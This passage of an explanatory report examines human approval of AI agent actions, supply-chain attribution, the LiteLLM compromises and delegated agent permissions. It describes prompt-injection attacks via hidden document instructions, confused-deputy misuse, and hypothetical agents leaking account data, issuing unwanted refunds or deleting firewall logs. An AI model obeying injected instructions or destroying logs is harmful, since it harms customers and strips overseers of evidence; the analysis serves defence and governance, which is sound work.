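Coding agents have produced much more field data, because many of them ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

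Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let practically any command run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. That may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most of the commands are probably harmless. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer sees 500 requests a day, of which 1 in 500 is harmful. She catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. Over 250 working days, she would catch 150 harmful requests, miss 100, and hold up legitimate work about 2,500 times, or ten times a day.

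This reviewer approves 97.9% of what she sees. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%, and someone who clicked "approve" without looking would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the best possible reviewer from the worst. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that users got lazier, since Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because she sees a danger in it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude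 Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt it more often. They have in effect moved from approving each action to watching the agent work, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while *auto mode*, Anthropic's automated AI classifier, blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

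The testers added little to the classifier's protection. They stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a motive to find this, because it was about to replace the prompts with the classifier. The testers were also working on code they didn't own, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But another AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. I'd expect a careful person to do better than 13.6%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes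 to live systems themselves.

### Fewer and riskier requests

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that reviewers should see fewer requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes requiring approval only for an agent's risky actions, much as the bank does with its card orders, and forbidding some actions altogether. It also proposes testing the hypothesis that people review less closely as requests pile up, which Anthropic's figures support.

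Suppose a filter now sends the invented reviewer only the 50 requests it rates riskiest out of the day's 500, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. In a seven-hour day, she has more than eight minutes for each request instead of 50 seconds. Suppose the extra time raises her catch rate from 60% to 85%, while she still wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests.

| | All 500 requests | The 50 riskiest |
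|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 50 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
| Harmful requests she sees in a year | 250 | 225 |
| Harmful requests she catches | 150 | 191 |
| Harmful requests that get through | 100 | 59 |
| Harmless requests she stops | About 2,500 | About 250 |

Of the 59 harmful requests that get through, the filter lets 25 through without sending them to her, and she misses the other 34. The gain depends on her using the extra time well. If she still caught only 60% of the harmful requests she sees, she would stop 135 a year instead of 150, and the filter would have made security worse. She has to catch more than two-thirds of them for the filter to improve security. The filter's accuracy matters just as much, because if it sent her only half of the harmful requests, she would stop fewer than before even if she caught every one she saw.

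### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations of an AI's answer have not reliably helped reviewers catch its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

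A better interface can help overseers less than they think. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager who judged the interface by speed and staff feedback would probably consider it a success.

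One remedy did improve results in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal and a score for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or quite large.

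The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models, so the physicians were getting an automated second opinion, which is somewhat different from becoming better at spotting errors themselves. A second opinion of this kind helps only when the other models don't share the first one's mistakes. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects.

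Two cheaper changes look promising for the bank's card orders. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The reviewer could compare the two addresses and record her view before the screen shows what the assistant proposed. The bank should also make it easy to reject an order. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If rejecting an order means filling in a form and approving it takes one click, the reviewer will approve more orders than she should.

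*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing agents' outputs afterward can't reliably catch their errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests having the agent confirm a task's goal and scope before it begins. The 39% rejection rate for plans makes this approach plausible, but nobody has yet shown that early confirmation catches more harmful actions.

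### The moral crumple zone

If overseers miss this much, it matters who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a system's failure on the human nearest the machine, who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

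One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

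The official French report of 2012 on the crash of Air France Flight 447 named several causes, including training and the feedback the plane gave its crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. They had made a basic mistake, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus computers rather than flying by hand. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so only the pilots were left to blame.

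A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 over the 2009 crash of flight AF447, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of revenue. Both said they would appeal. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the investigating judges, who had wanted to drop the case in 2019.

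A court can hold people responsible beyond the person closest to the failure, but in this case that took 17 years and a determined association of victims' families. The clinic's receptionist, who has four seconds per message, is unlikely to have that kind of support.

Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. If an AI data leak comes to light slowly, people might likewise blame the system rather than its overseer. The overseer is more likely to be blamed if the news breaks on the first day and a log records that she clicked "approve".

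### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight rules can do harm even before an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and that by relying on it anyway, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency that would struggle to defend a fully automated system can adopt it by promising that a person will check the results. This gives everyone a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier blame that person later. One of Green's cases is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that resulted from police use of face recognition.

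Green wrote before companies used language models as agents, but the experiments since then mostly support his first claim. His second claim is harder to test because it depends on what an organisation would have done without the overseer. The invented reviewer, for example, catches 150 harmful requests a year and misses 100. She prevents 150 harms if the bank would otherwise have let every request through. But if the bank allowed such requests only because it had a reviewer, and would otherwise have forbidden them, appointing her has led to 100 harms.

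Defenders of oversight can reply that some designs improve results, as the traffic-light trial shows, and Green concedes that design can help. They can also point out that an overseer's ability can be measured. ETSI's guide already advises companies to measure their reviewers' performance. Green would go further and require government agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

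The bank should test the reviewer before launch, because an organisation that has already launched a product will be reluctant to withdraw it over a bad test. It could run its fake card orders for a few months while the assistant only drafts orders and staff still place them. It should decide beforehand how many misses it will accept. If the reviewer misses more than that, the assistant shouldn't get permission to send cards to new addresses.

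## Why failures in AI supply chains are hard to attribute

Suppose the order reviewer passes her test, the bank launches its card assistant, and the assistant then sends a customer's account details to a stranger. The bank can find out what its own staff did, but other companies made most of the assistant, and the mistake may be theirs. *Attribution* means working out which component, decision or person caused a failure. To do that, the bank would need answers from companies it has no contract with, including some it has never heard of.

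### From training data to a customer's chat

An *AI supply chain* consists of the organisations that contribute data, models, software, hosting or integration to one AI system. In a hypothetical chain for the bank's assistant, a data company copies posts from an internet forum and pays a contractor to label them. The model company trains its language model on the labelled posts in a cloud company's data centre. The integrator buys access to the model through a reseller and fine-tunes it on 5,000 sample banking chats. It writes the software that connects the model to the bank's records, using some free components from the internet, and runs the assistant on a second cloud company's computers. The bank sets the assistant's permissions and puts it on its website, where a customer asks about a lost card.

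About ten organisations have contributed by this point, and the bank may have a contract only with the integrator. The person harmed may not be part of the chain, since the assistant could leak the records of a customer who has never used it.

Nissenbaum noted in 1996 that programs contain other people's modules. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has changed since then because companies now rent many components as services. The supplier keeps the component on its own computers and controls it after the sale. Each time the bank's customer types a question, the integrator's software sends it to a model that neither the integrator nor the bank can inspect.

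They call the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain the *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The bank can see the integrator and possibly the reseller. The model company, at the other end of the chain, may see only the reseller. The chain can also vary from one chat to the next. The integrator's free translation model handles questions in Portuguese but not in English, so two leaks from the same assistant may involve different companies.

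### Mapping the companies

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to try to trace relationships beyond this horizon. They started with 36 organisations that provide large models and ran automated Google searches for their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026, which produced more than 13,000 documents. A language model read each document twice and listed the relationships it described, such as one organisation supplying, funding or owning another. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

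The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail they looked at in 45, found an error in one, and couldn't verify the other four, in some cases because the web page had disappeared.

The established ties between companies, shown in the table, are very concentrated. The last column comes from squaring each company's share of the ties, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. Four companies with a quarter each would score four, so a low score next to a large number of companies means that a few of them hold most of the ties.

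| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Some of this concentration comes from the method. The search began with 36 model providers, which tends to put them at the centre, and famous companies get more press coverage. About 80% of the links are each supported by only one document. The figures also count reported relationships rather than money or computing power, and Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures are not quite consistent. The share held by the top 10% has trended upward, and so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which by their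 definition indicates a more even spread.

The broad finding is still believable, and it matters to the bank because a second assistant bought as a backup may run on the same model or the same cloud as the first. One supplier's mistake could then disable both. The bank may not be able to see this shared dependence from the names on its contracts. For example, the data lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

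After a leak, a regulator could use such a map to list the companies to question, but not to decide which was at fault. The map's links show only which companies supply which others, not how carefully any of them behaved.

### What each company doesn't know

A bank that has identified every supplier may still not know what risks they have passed on to it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

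Suppliers mostly withhold information for commercial reasons. The model company may have a list of attacks that still work, but ETSI's standard only recommends that it share its test findings. Buyers are secretive too. A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues said that a company's use of AI "would almost be a trade secret", because it reveals which market the company is after. The model company may therefore never learn that a buyer is using its model to read bank records.

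The bank could negotiate a right to information, but Reed and colleagues point out that this assumes the bank can specify what information it wants. A bank that has never heard of instructions hidden in white text won't ask how the model handles them. Reed and colleagues also describe an incentive to remain ignorant, because monitoring its AI closely creates proof that a firm knew about a problem, when it could otherwise plausibly say it had no idea.

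Honest suppliers can also create risks without noticing. Suppose that in all 5,000 of the integrator's sample chats, a helpful clerk does whatever the latest message asks. Fine-tuning on these chats makes the model better at banking but slightly worse at ignoring instructions hidden in a document. The integrator tests only for accuracy and politeness, so it misses the change. The model company accurately reported that the version it sold resists such attacks. An investigator could read both companies' reports, find no false statements, and still not know why the assistant obeyed the stranger.

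Other risks appear only when systems work together. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, imagine hospitals that use one company's software to turn doctors' speech into notes and another company's model to estimate, from patients' records, their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model starts to misjudge some patients, doctors respond too slowly to high-risk cases, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product.

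The sepsis company loses the contracts even though it changed nothing, and it may not know that the speech company exists. The speech company sees only that its product has improved. If the hospitals switch to another sepsis model that reads the same notes, the problem may come back.

Hopkins and colleagues think a company that owned the whole chain could find and repair the fault more easily, because it would control every part. But it could also hide the fault and blame the hospital for misusing the product. In their example, an independent company that runs the patient records system may be best placed to notice the fault, since it sees both the notes coming in and the predictions going out. It would need a reason to look, though, and its main concern is to avoid liability for the others' failures.

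More testing helps only if somebody tests the components together. Cobbe and colleagues note that each supplier may have tested its component under different assumptions about what an attacker would do, and that guarantees for separate parts may not hold for the whole. The bank is the first company in the chain with the whole assistant to test, but it probably has the least AI expertise.

### Contracts and updates

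Even when a company could find the cause of a failure, its contract may give it no reason to try. Large AI suppliers typically offer smaller customers standard, non-negotiable terms that disclaim the supplier's responsibility for whatever happens when people use the service. Free software often has a similar disclaimer. Nguyen and colleagues say the licence for OpenClaw, the AI agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer, disclaims liability across its whole supply chain.

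A disclaimer can determine who pays for a harm without establishing who caused it. A supplier that owes nothing regardless of the cause has little reason to have its engineers spend two weeks investigating, or to let the bank see its files. Hopkins and colleagues warn that injured people may have to go from one company's support desk to the next.

Contracts don't always determine who is legally responsible. AI suppliers often claim to be *processors* under EU data protection law, companies that only handle data on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties than the *controller*, which decides how the data is used. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently looked at what companies actually do rather than what their contracts call them. Someone still has to sue or persuade a regulator to investigate, which a small customer can rarely afford.

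Regulators can also shift duties back to suppliers. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a British financial firm must make sure its supplier discloses problems that could affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives auditors access to its data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led suppliers of outsourced IT to offer special terms for financial customers. They expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents because an agent's mistakes are hard to predict. A clinic has no such rule to cite when it negotiates with a supplier.

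Updates cause a different problem, because the model that failed may no longer be available to test. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks the account details on Monday and the model company replaces the model on Thursday. On Friday the integrator gives the assistant the stranger's document again, and the assistant doesn't follow its instructions. The new model may have fixed the weakness, or the attack may work only occasionally, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. An attack that works on average once in 200 attempts would fail 100 times in a row about 61% of the time, even on the original model, so the integrator could easily conclude that its product was never vulnerable.

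### Three safeguards and one breach

Even in the unrealistic case where every company shared its records and all the facts were known, it could still be impossible to say how much of the breach each company caused.

In this invented example, the bank's assistant has three safeguards against prompt injection. The model company trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, but this training fails against 10% of attacks. The integrator's filter misses 20%, and the bank's check for account details in outgoing messages misses 25%. If the three fail independently, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5% of attacks get past all of them, or five in every 1,000.

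In any of those five, there would have been no breach if the model had ignored the instruction, the filter had caught it, or the bank had stopped the message. Each company's failure was necessary, so each can truthfully say that the breach wouldn't have happened without the other two. All three companies caused the breach, but establishing that doesn't provide a way to divide the damage among them.

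A court or an insurer that wanted percentages would have to choose a rule, and reasonable rules disagree.

| Rule for dividing the blame | Model company | Integrator | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, because every miss was necessary | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| In proportion to how often each safeguard misses | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| In proportion to the breaches each would prevent by cutting its miss rate by five percentage points | 53% | 26% | 21% |

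The last row gives the largest share to the model company, which has the best safeguard, because a five-point improvement would prevent the most attacks there. Cutting the model company's miss rate from 10% to 5% would reduce successful attacks from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5, while cutting the bank's from 25% to 20% would reduce them only to 4. The bank therefore gets the largest share under one rule and the smallest under another, even though nobody disputes the facts.

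The necessity test also identifies too many causes. The breach wouldn't have happened without the attacker, the bank's decision to let the assistant read account details, or the integrator's decision to accept uploaded documents. To narrow the list, a forum has to ask what each company had a duty to do and whether it did it. Whether a miss rate shows a failure of duty depends on what rate was achievable. A 10% rate would be careless if competing models missed only 2%, while a 25% rate might be the best anyone could achieve.

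The 0.5% figure is also probably too low, because it holds only if an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose the integrator built its filter on the same language model as the assistant, and the bank bought a checker built on that model too. All three may then miss the same attacks, such as instructions written in a rare language. If 2% of attacks get past all three safeguards for this reason, and the overall miss rates stay at 10%, 20% and 25%, the share that gets through rises from 0.5% to about 2.3%. In the worst case, where the other two safeguards miss everything the model misses, the share is 10%.

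None of the companies would discover this by testing its own safeguard, because the individual miss rates haven't changed. The shared blind spot also affects who should answer for the breaches, since it would cause about 20 of the 23. The decision to build three safeguards on one model would therefore have done more damage than any single safeguard's weakness. Perhaps nobody made that decision, because the integrator and the bank may each have picked the most popular model on the market. Hopkins and colleagues warn that this sort of convergence can spread one flaw through a whole industry.

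Attackers increase the risk further because they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds the shared blind spot would need only one attempt.

### Two rules for deciding who answers

If the causes of a failure can't be clearly separated, the law or a contract has to assign duties on some other basis. Reed and colleagues propose assigning them according to each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated firm that uses the AI as the main one responsible. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier argued, similarly, that accountability should depend on what each company does in the chain, with particular attention to the largest suppliers and little to companies whose services have no real effect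 on the outcome.

For the bank's leak, the proposal gives sensible results when the facts are clear. If the model company knew that hidden instructions in documents still worked and told nobody, it could have prevented the harm with a warning. If the integrator asked for access to whole customer files when the assistant needed only balances, it contributed a risk that it controlled. The bank could have refused that access. The volunteer who wrote the free translation model also contributed, but doesn't know the bank exists and can't control how anyone uses the model, so the duty falls on the integrator who chose it.

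The proposal is less helpful when the four considerations conflict. The model company knows the most about the attack, while the bank has the most control over what the attack can reach, and the rule doesn't specify whether knowledge or control should weigh more. If "knowledge" means what a company actually knew, a company that never tested its model would also have fewer duties than one that tested it thoroughly. The rule therefore has to cover what a company *should* have known, which again raises the question of how much testing is enough. Whoever applies the rule also needs information that suppliers hold beyond the accountability horizon.

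The alternative is to make the final deployer, in this case the bank, answerable for everything the assistant does. The great advantage is that an injured customer can hold her bank responsible without tracing the supply chain. The bank also chose the assistant, profits from it and decides what it can access. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which someone pays for harm whether or not they were at fault.

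Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for deploying a decision-making system and using its output. Had the argument succeeded, any organisation could have avoided its duties by buying software it didn't understand.

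But if only the deployer is responsible, the cheaper fix may not get made. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model company supplies 1,000 banks and could halve its miss rate for £2 million, while each bank could halve its own for £50,000. Either step would halve a bank's successful attacks, from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5, but it would cost the industry £50 million for every bank to make its own fix, compared with £2 million for the model company's. If only the banks answer for breaches, the model company has no direct reason to spend anything. The banks could pay it £2,000 each to make the fix, but each would prefer to let the others pay, and a supplier with standard terms may not be interested.

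If the model company alone were responsible for failures, companies that use its models would have little reason to limit the risks. A bank could give its AI assistant access to all the bank's records and leave the model company liable for the consequences.

Another objection is that a deployer may be unable to do what the law requires. Cobbe and colleagues made this point about the EU's proposed AI Act, under which a company that put a system to a new use could become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested it. They feared that such companies would pretend to comply because they could not actually do so. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring the original provider to help, unless that provider has forbidden high-risk use.

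The best arrangement is probably for the customer to claim the full loss from the bank, and for the bank to recover money from its suppliers according to the four considerations. The customer gets a quick answer, while companies that can afford lawyers argue more slowly about their shares. This works only if the suppliers' contracts allow such claims, and many don't. A small clinic in the bank's position could go bankrupt before it recovered anything, so it would need insurance or a legal limit on the liability suppliers can disclaim.

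Regulators could also supervise the largest suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has had the power to designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit yearly self-assessments, test how it would cope with disasters and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be among those designated by the end of 2026. Microsoft funded their research, but that gives no reason to doubt this part of their argument, since bringing suppliers under financial regulation is hardly in Microsoft's interest. However, the regime exists to prevent disruption across the financial system, so a leak of one bank's customer records would probably be too small to fall within its scope.

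### The LiteLLM compromises

On 21 October 2026, for example, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. LiteLLM is a free software component that developers use to connect their products to many companies' AI models through a single interface. An integrator might well put it inside a bank's assistant without the bank noticing.

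In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's staff traced the attack to their own mistake. In May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The attacker used the key on 10 October and eventually gained control of all the company's code.

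The company had also weakened a safeguard that week. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. To get bug fixes out faster, the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used two stolen identities to start and approve one.

Wang adds that the attacker already had enough power to remove the stricter rule, and probably used the two identities to attract less attention. If so, relaxing the rule wasn't a necessary cause of the breach, unlike the misses in the three-safeguard example. Relaxing it was still risky, and may have deprived the company of an early warning. A forum that looked only for necessary causes would overlook that decision.

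The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on Python's main public software library for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of organisations affected is harder to establish, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen passwords for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use.

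LiteLLM responded better than most of this section would lead readers to expect. Two days after the attack, it published a detailed explanation under the names of its director of security and an engineer, and admitted that some of its earlier updates had been wrong. It said it was cancelling every key and password belonging to its systems. But in Bovens's terms, a public explanation is transparency rather than accountability. The explanation also doesn't identify who should have cancelled the master key. It says that "key revocation did not occur for the master key", which may mean that nobody was responsible for the task or that the company preferred not to name who was.

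An earlier compromise of the same component was harder to attribute. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes how attackers first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. LiteLLM's systems installed the altered scanner automatically, and the attackers used it to put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. CloudSEK, a security firm, estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia and Samsung, but it based this figure on indirect evidence and recommended verifying it independently.

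In that attack, LiteLLM was compromised through its supplier and then passed the harm on to its own users. The attackers got in through a tool for finding security flaws. A bank that lost data would have had to trace the loss through its integrator and LiteLLM to that tool, which the bank had never bought and whose maker was well beyond its accountability horizon.

The two rules assign responsibility differently in these cases. In October, LiteLLM introduced the risk, knew about the exposed key, controlled it and could have cancelled it in minutes, so all four of Reed's considerations point to LiteLLM. If the final deployer were responsible for everything, a bank would have to compensate its customers for harm caused by a key it could never have cancelled.

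But the bank and its integrator could have limited what a stolen password gave access to. They could also have waited a day before installing new versions, which would have avoided both malicious releases but left them without the latest security fixes for that day. The October attack doesn't settle whether a careful company should wait, since the same delay would be a mistake when the new version fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

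## When AI agents act under delegated permission

The thief in the October LiteLLM attack used stolen passwords to act as other people. An AI agent can also act on behalf of a person or organisation, but with their permission. Giving an agent this permission is called *delegation*. Companies want agents because of delegation, as an agent that needed an employee for every login would save little time. But when an agent does something harmful, the records may show that it had valid permission but not who, if anyone, wanted the action taken.

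### How authority reaches an agent

Suppose the bank lets its card assistant refund disputed payments of up to £200. The head of customer service approves the plan. An engineer creates an account for the assistant in the refund system and gets a *token* for it, a long string of characters that works like a password for software. Anyone who presents the token can do whatever the account can do. The engineer stores the token where the assistant's software can read it.

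A customer then complains that a shop charged her £40 twice. The language model can't move money itself, so it writes a refund request, and the software around it sends the request to the refund system with the token. The refund system, which engineers call one of the agent's *tools*, checks that the token permits refunds and pays.

Agents can also pass work on. The assistant might create one *sub-agent* to read the customer's statement and another to make the refund, and give the second one the token. The Australian Signals Directorate and five security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that operators can't always see when an agent starts secondary tasks or creates sub-agents.

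Before a customer receives a £40 refund, permission from the head of customer service passes through an engineer, an account, a token, an AI agent and a sub-agent. The refund system checks only the token, so it would pay a £40 refund the customer requested, a £200 refund triggered by a hidden instruction in her uploaded receipt, or a refund requested by a thief who had copied the token.

### Where the link to a person breaks

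Sharing credentials is the simplest way to lose track of which agent took an action. If a bank gives four agents the same token, its refund system records every refund under one name, and an investigator can't tell which agent issued each one. The bank also can't cut off one agent without stopping the other three, so people will hesitate to cut off any of them.

An agent can also keep its permissions after the reason for granting them has ended. For example, a loan officer starts an agent at nine in the morning with her own access to customer files, then moves to another department at noon. If the software checked her permissions only when the agent started, the agent can read loan files all afternoon even though she is no longer authorised to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent with this fault. An attacker takes over a scheduling component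 that the company added without a proper review. Because the agent relies on saved authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request, and through them reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Another of the agencies' imaginary companies makes the same mistake over a longer period. Its procurement agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the procurement agent took every one of these actions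 under its own identity.

Security specialists use the term *confused deputy* for a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. The log shows the program's account but not the person who misled it, so a fraud team that searches for payments by unknown accounts will miss any payments made this way.

In a third scenario, the instruction comes from inside the company. An employee who isn't in the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs and the evidence they contained.

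### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies discuss much of this as accountability, but most of what they describe is a problem of attribution. In their example, several agents approve a payment together, one planning, one retrieving information and one carrying out the plan. If the payment is wrong, investigators struggle to tell which agent or design choice caused the error, and running the agents again may not reproduce it. Some tools also work outside the part of the system the company monitors, and agents can act faster than anyone can watch.

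The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners first recommend giving every agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. They want the company to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent. The registry would also help the bank build the inventory it needs before it can name risk owners.

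Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. The recommendation on delegation is loosely worded, but it seems to mean that an agent may pass on authority only with an expiry time and a "recorded grant chain", a record of who gave which permission to whom. For the £40 refund, the chain could show that the head of customer service authorised the assistant to refund up to £200 until the end of the year, and that the assistant authorised a sub-agent to refund £40 to one customer within ten minutes. An investigator could then trace the refund back to a person. If the refund system also enforced the limits in the chain, it would reject a £200 request from the sub-agent.

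Once agents are running, the agencies want the company to verify identity and permission again for each request. For high-impact actions, the agent should get a credential only when it needs one. Staff should monitor the agent's inputs, outputs and internal activity, and regularly audit changes to its privileges.

The agencies also want a human to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and they say designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who had taken it over could have it treat a large payment as routine. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a human has reviewed and approved them, which would probably have stopped the employee with the firewall logs.

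The agencies say much less about who should answer for an agent. They tell companies to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors, but they don't suggest to whom. A company could follow the technical advice closely and prove that agent 14 made a payment with a permission from agent 9, even though no one had agreed to answer for agent 9. The agencies also list dozens of measures without ranking them. A clinic with one IT manager can't do them all, and it would benefit more from separate tokens and narrow permissions than from several independent monitoring systems.

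The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners start with their most demanding advice, which is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The bank's assistant already breaks this rule by looking up balances. The agencies have a good reason to be cautious, since they think standards and methods for testing agents are still immature. But many companies will ignore a rule that excludes most of the jobs they want agents for, and those companies most need the rest of the advice.

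### Duties in Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the principle that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA issued the first version in January 2026 and revised it in May and June after hearing from more than 60 companies.

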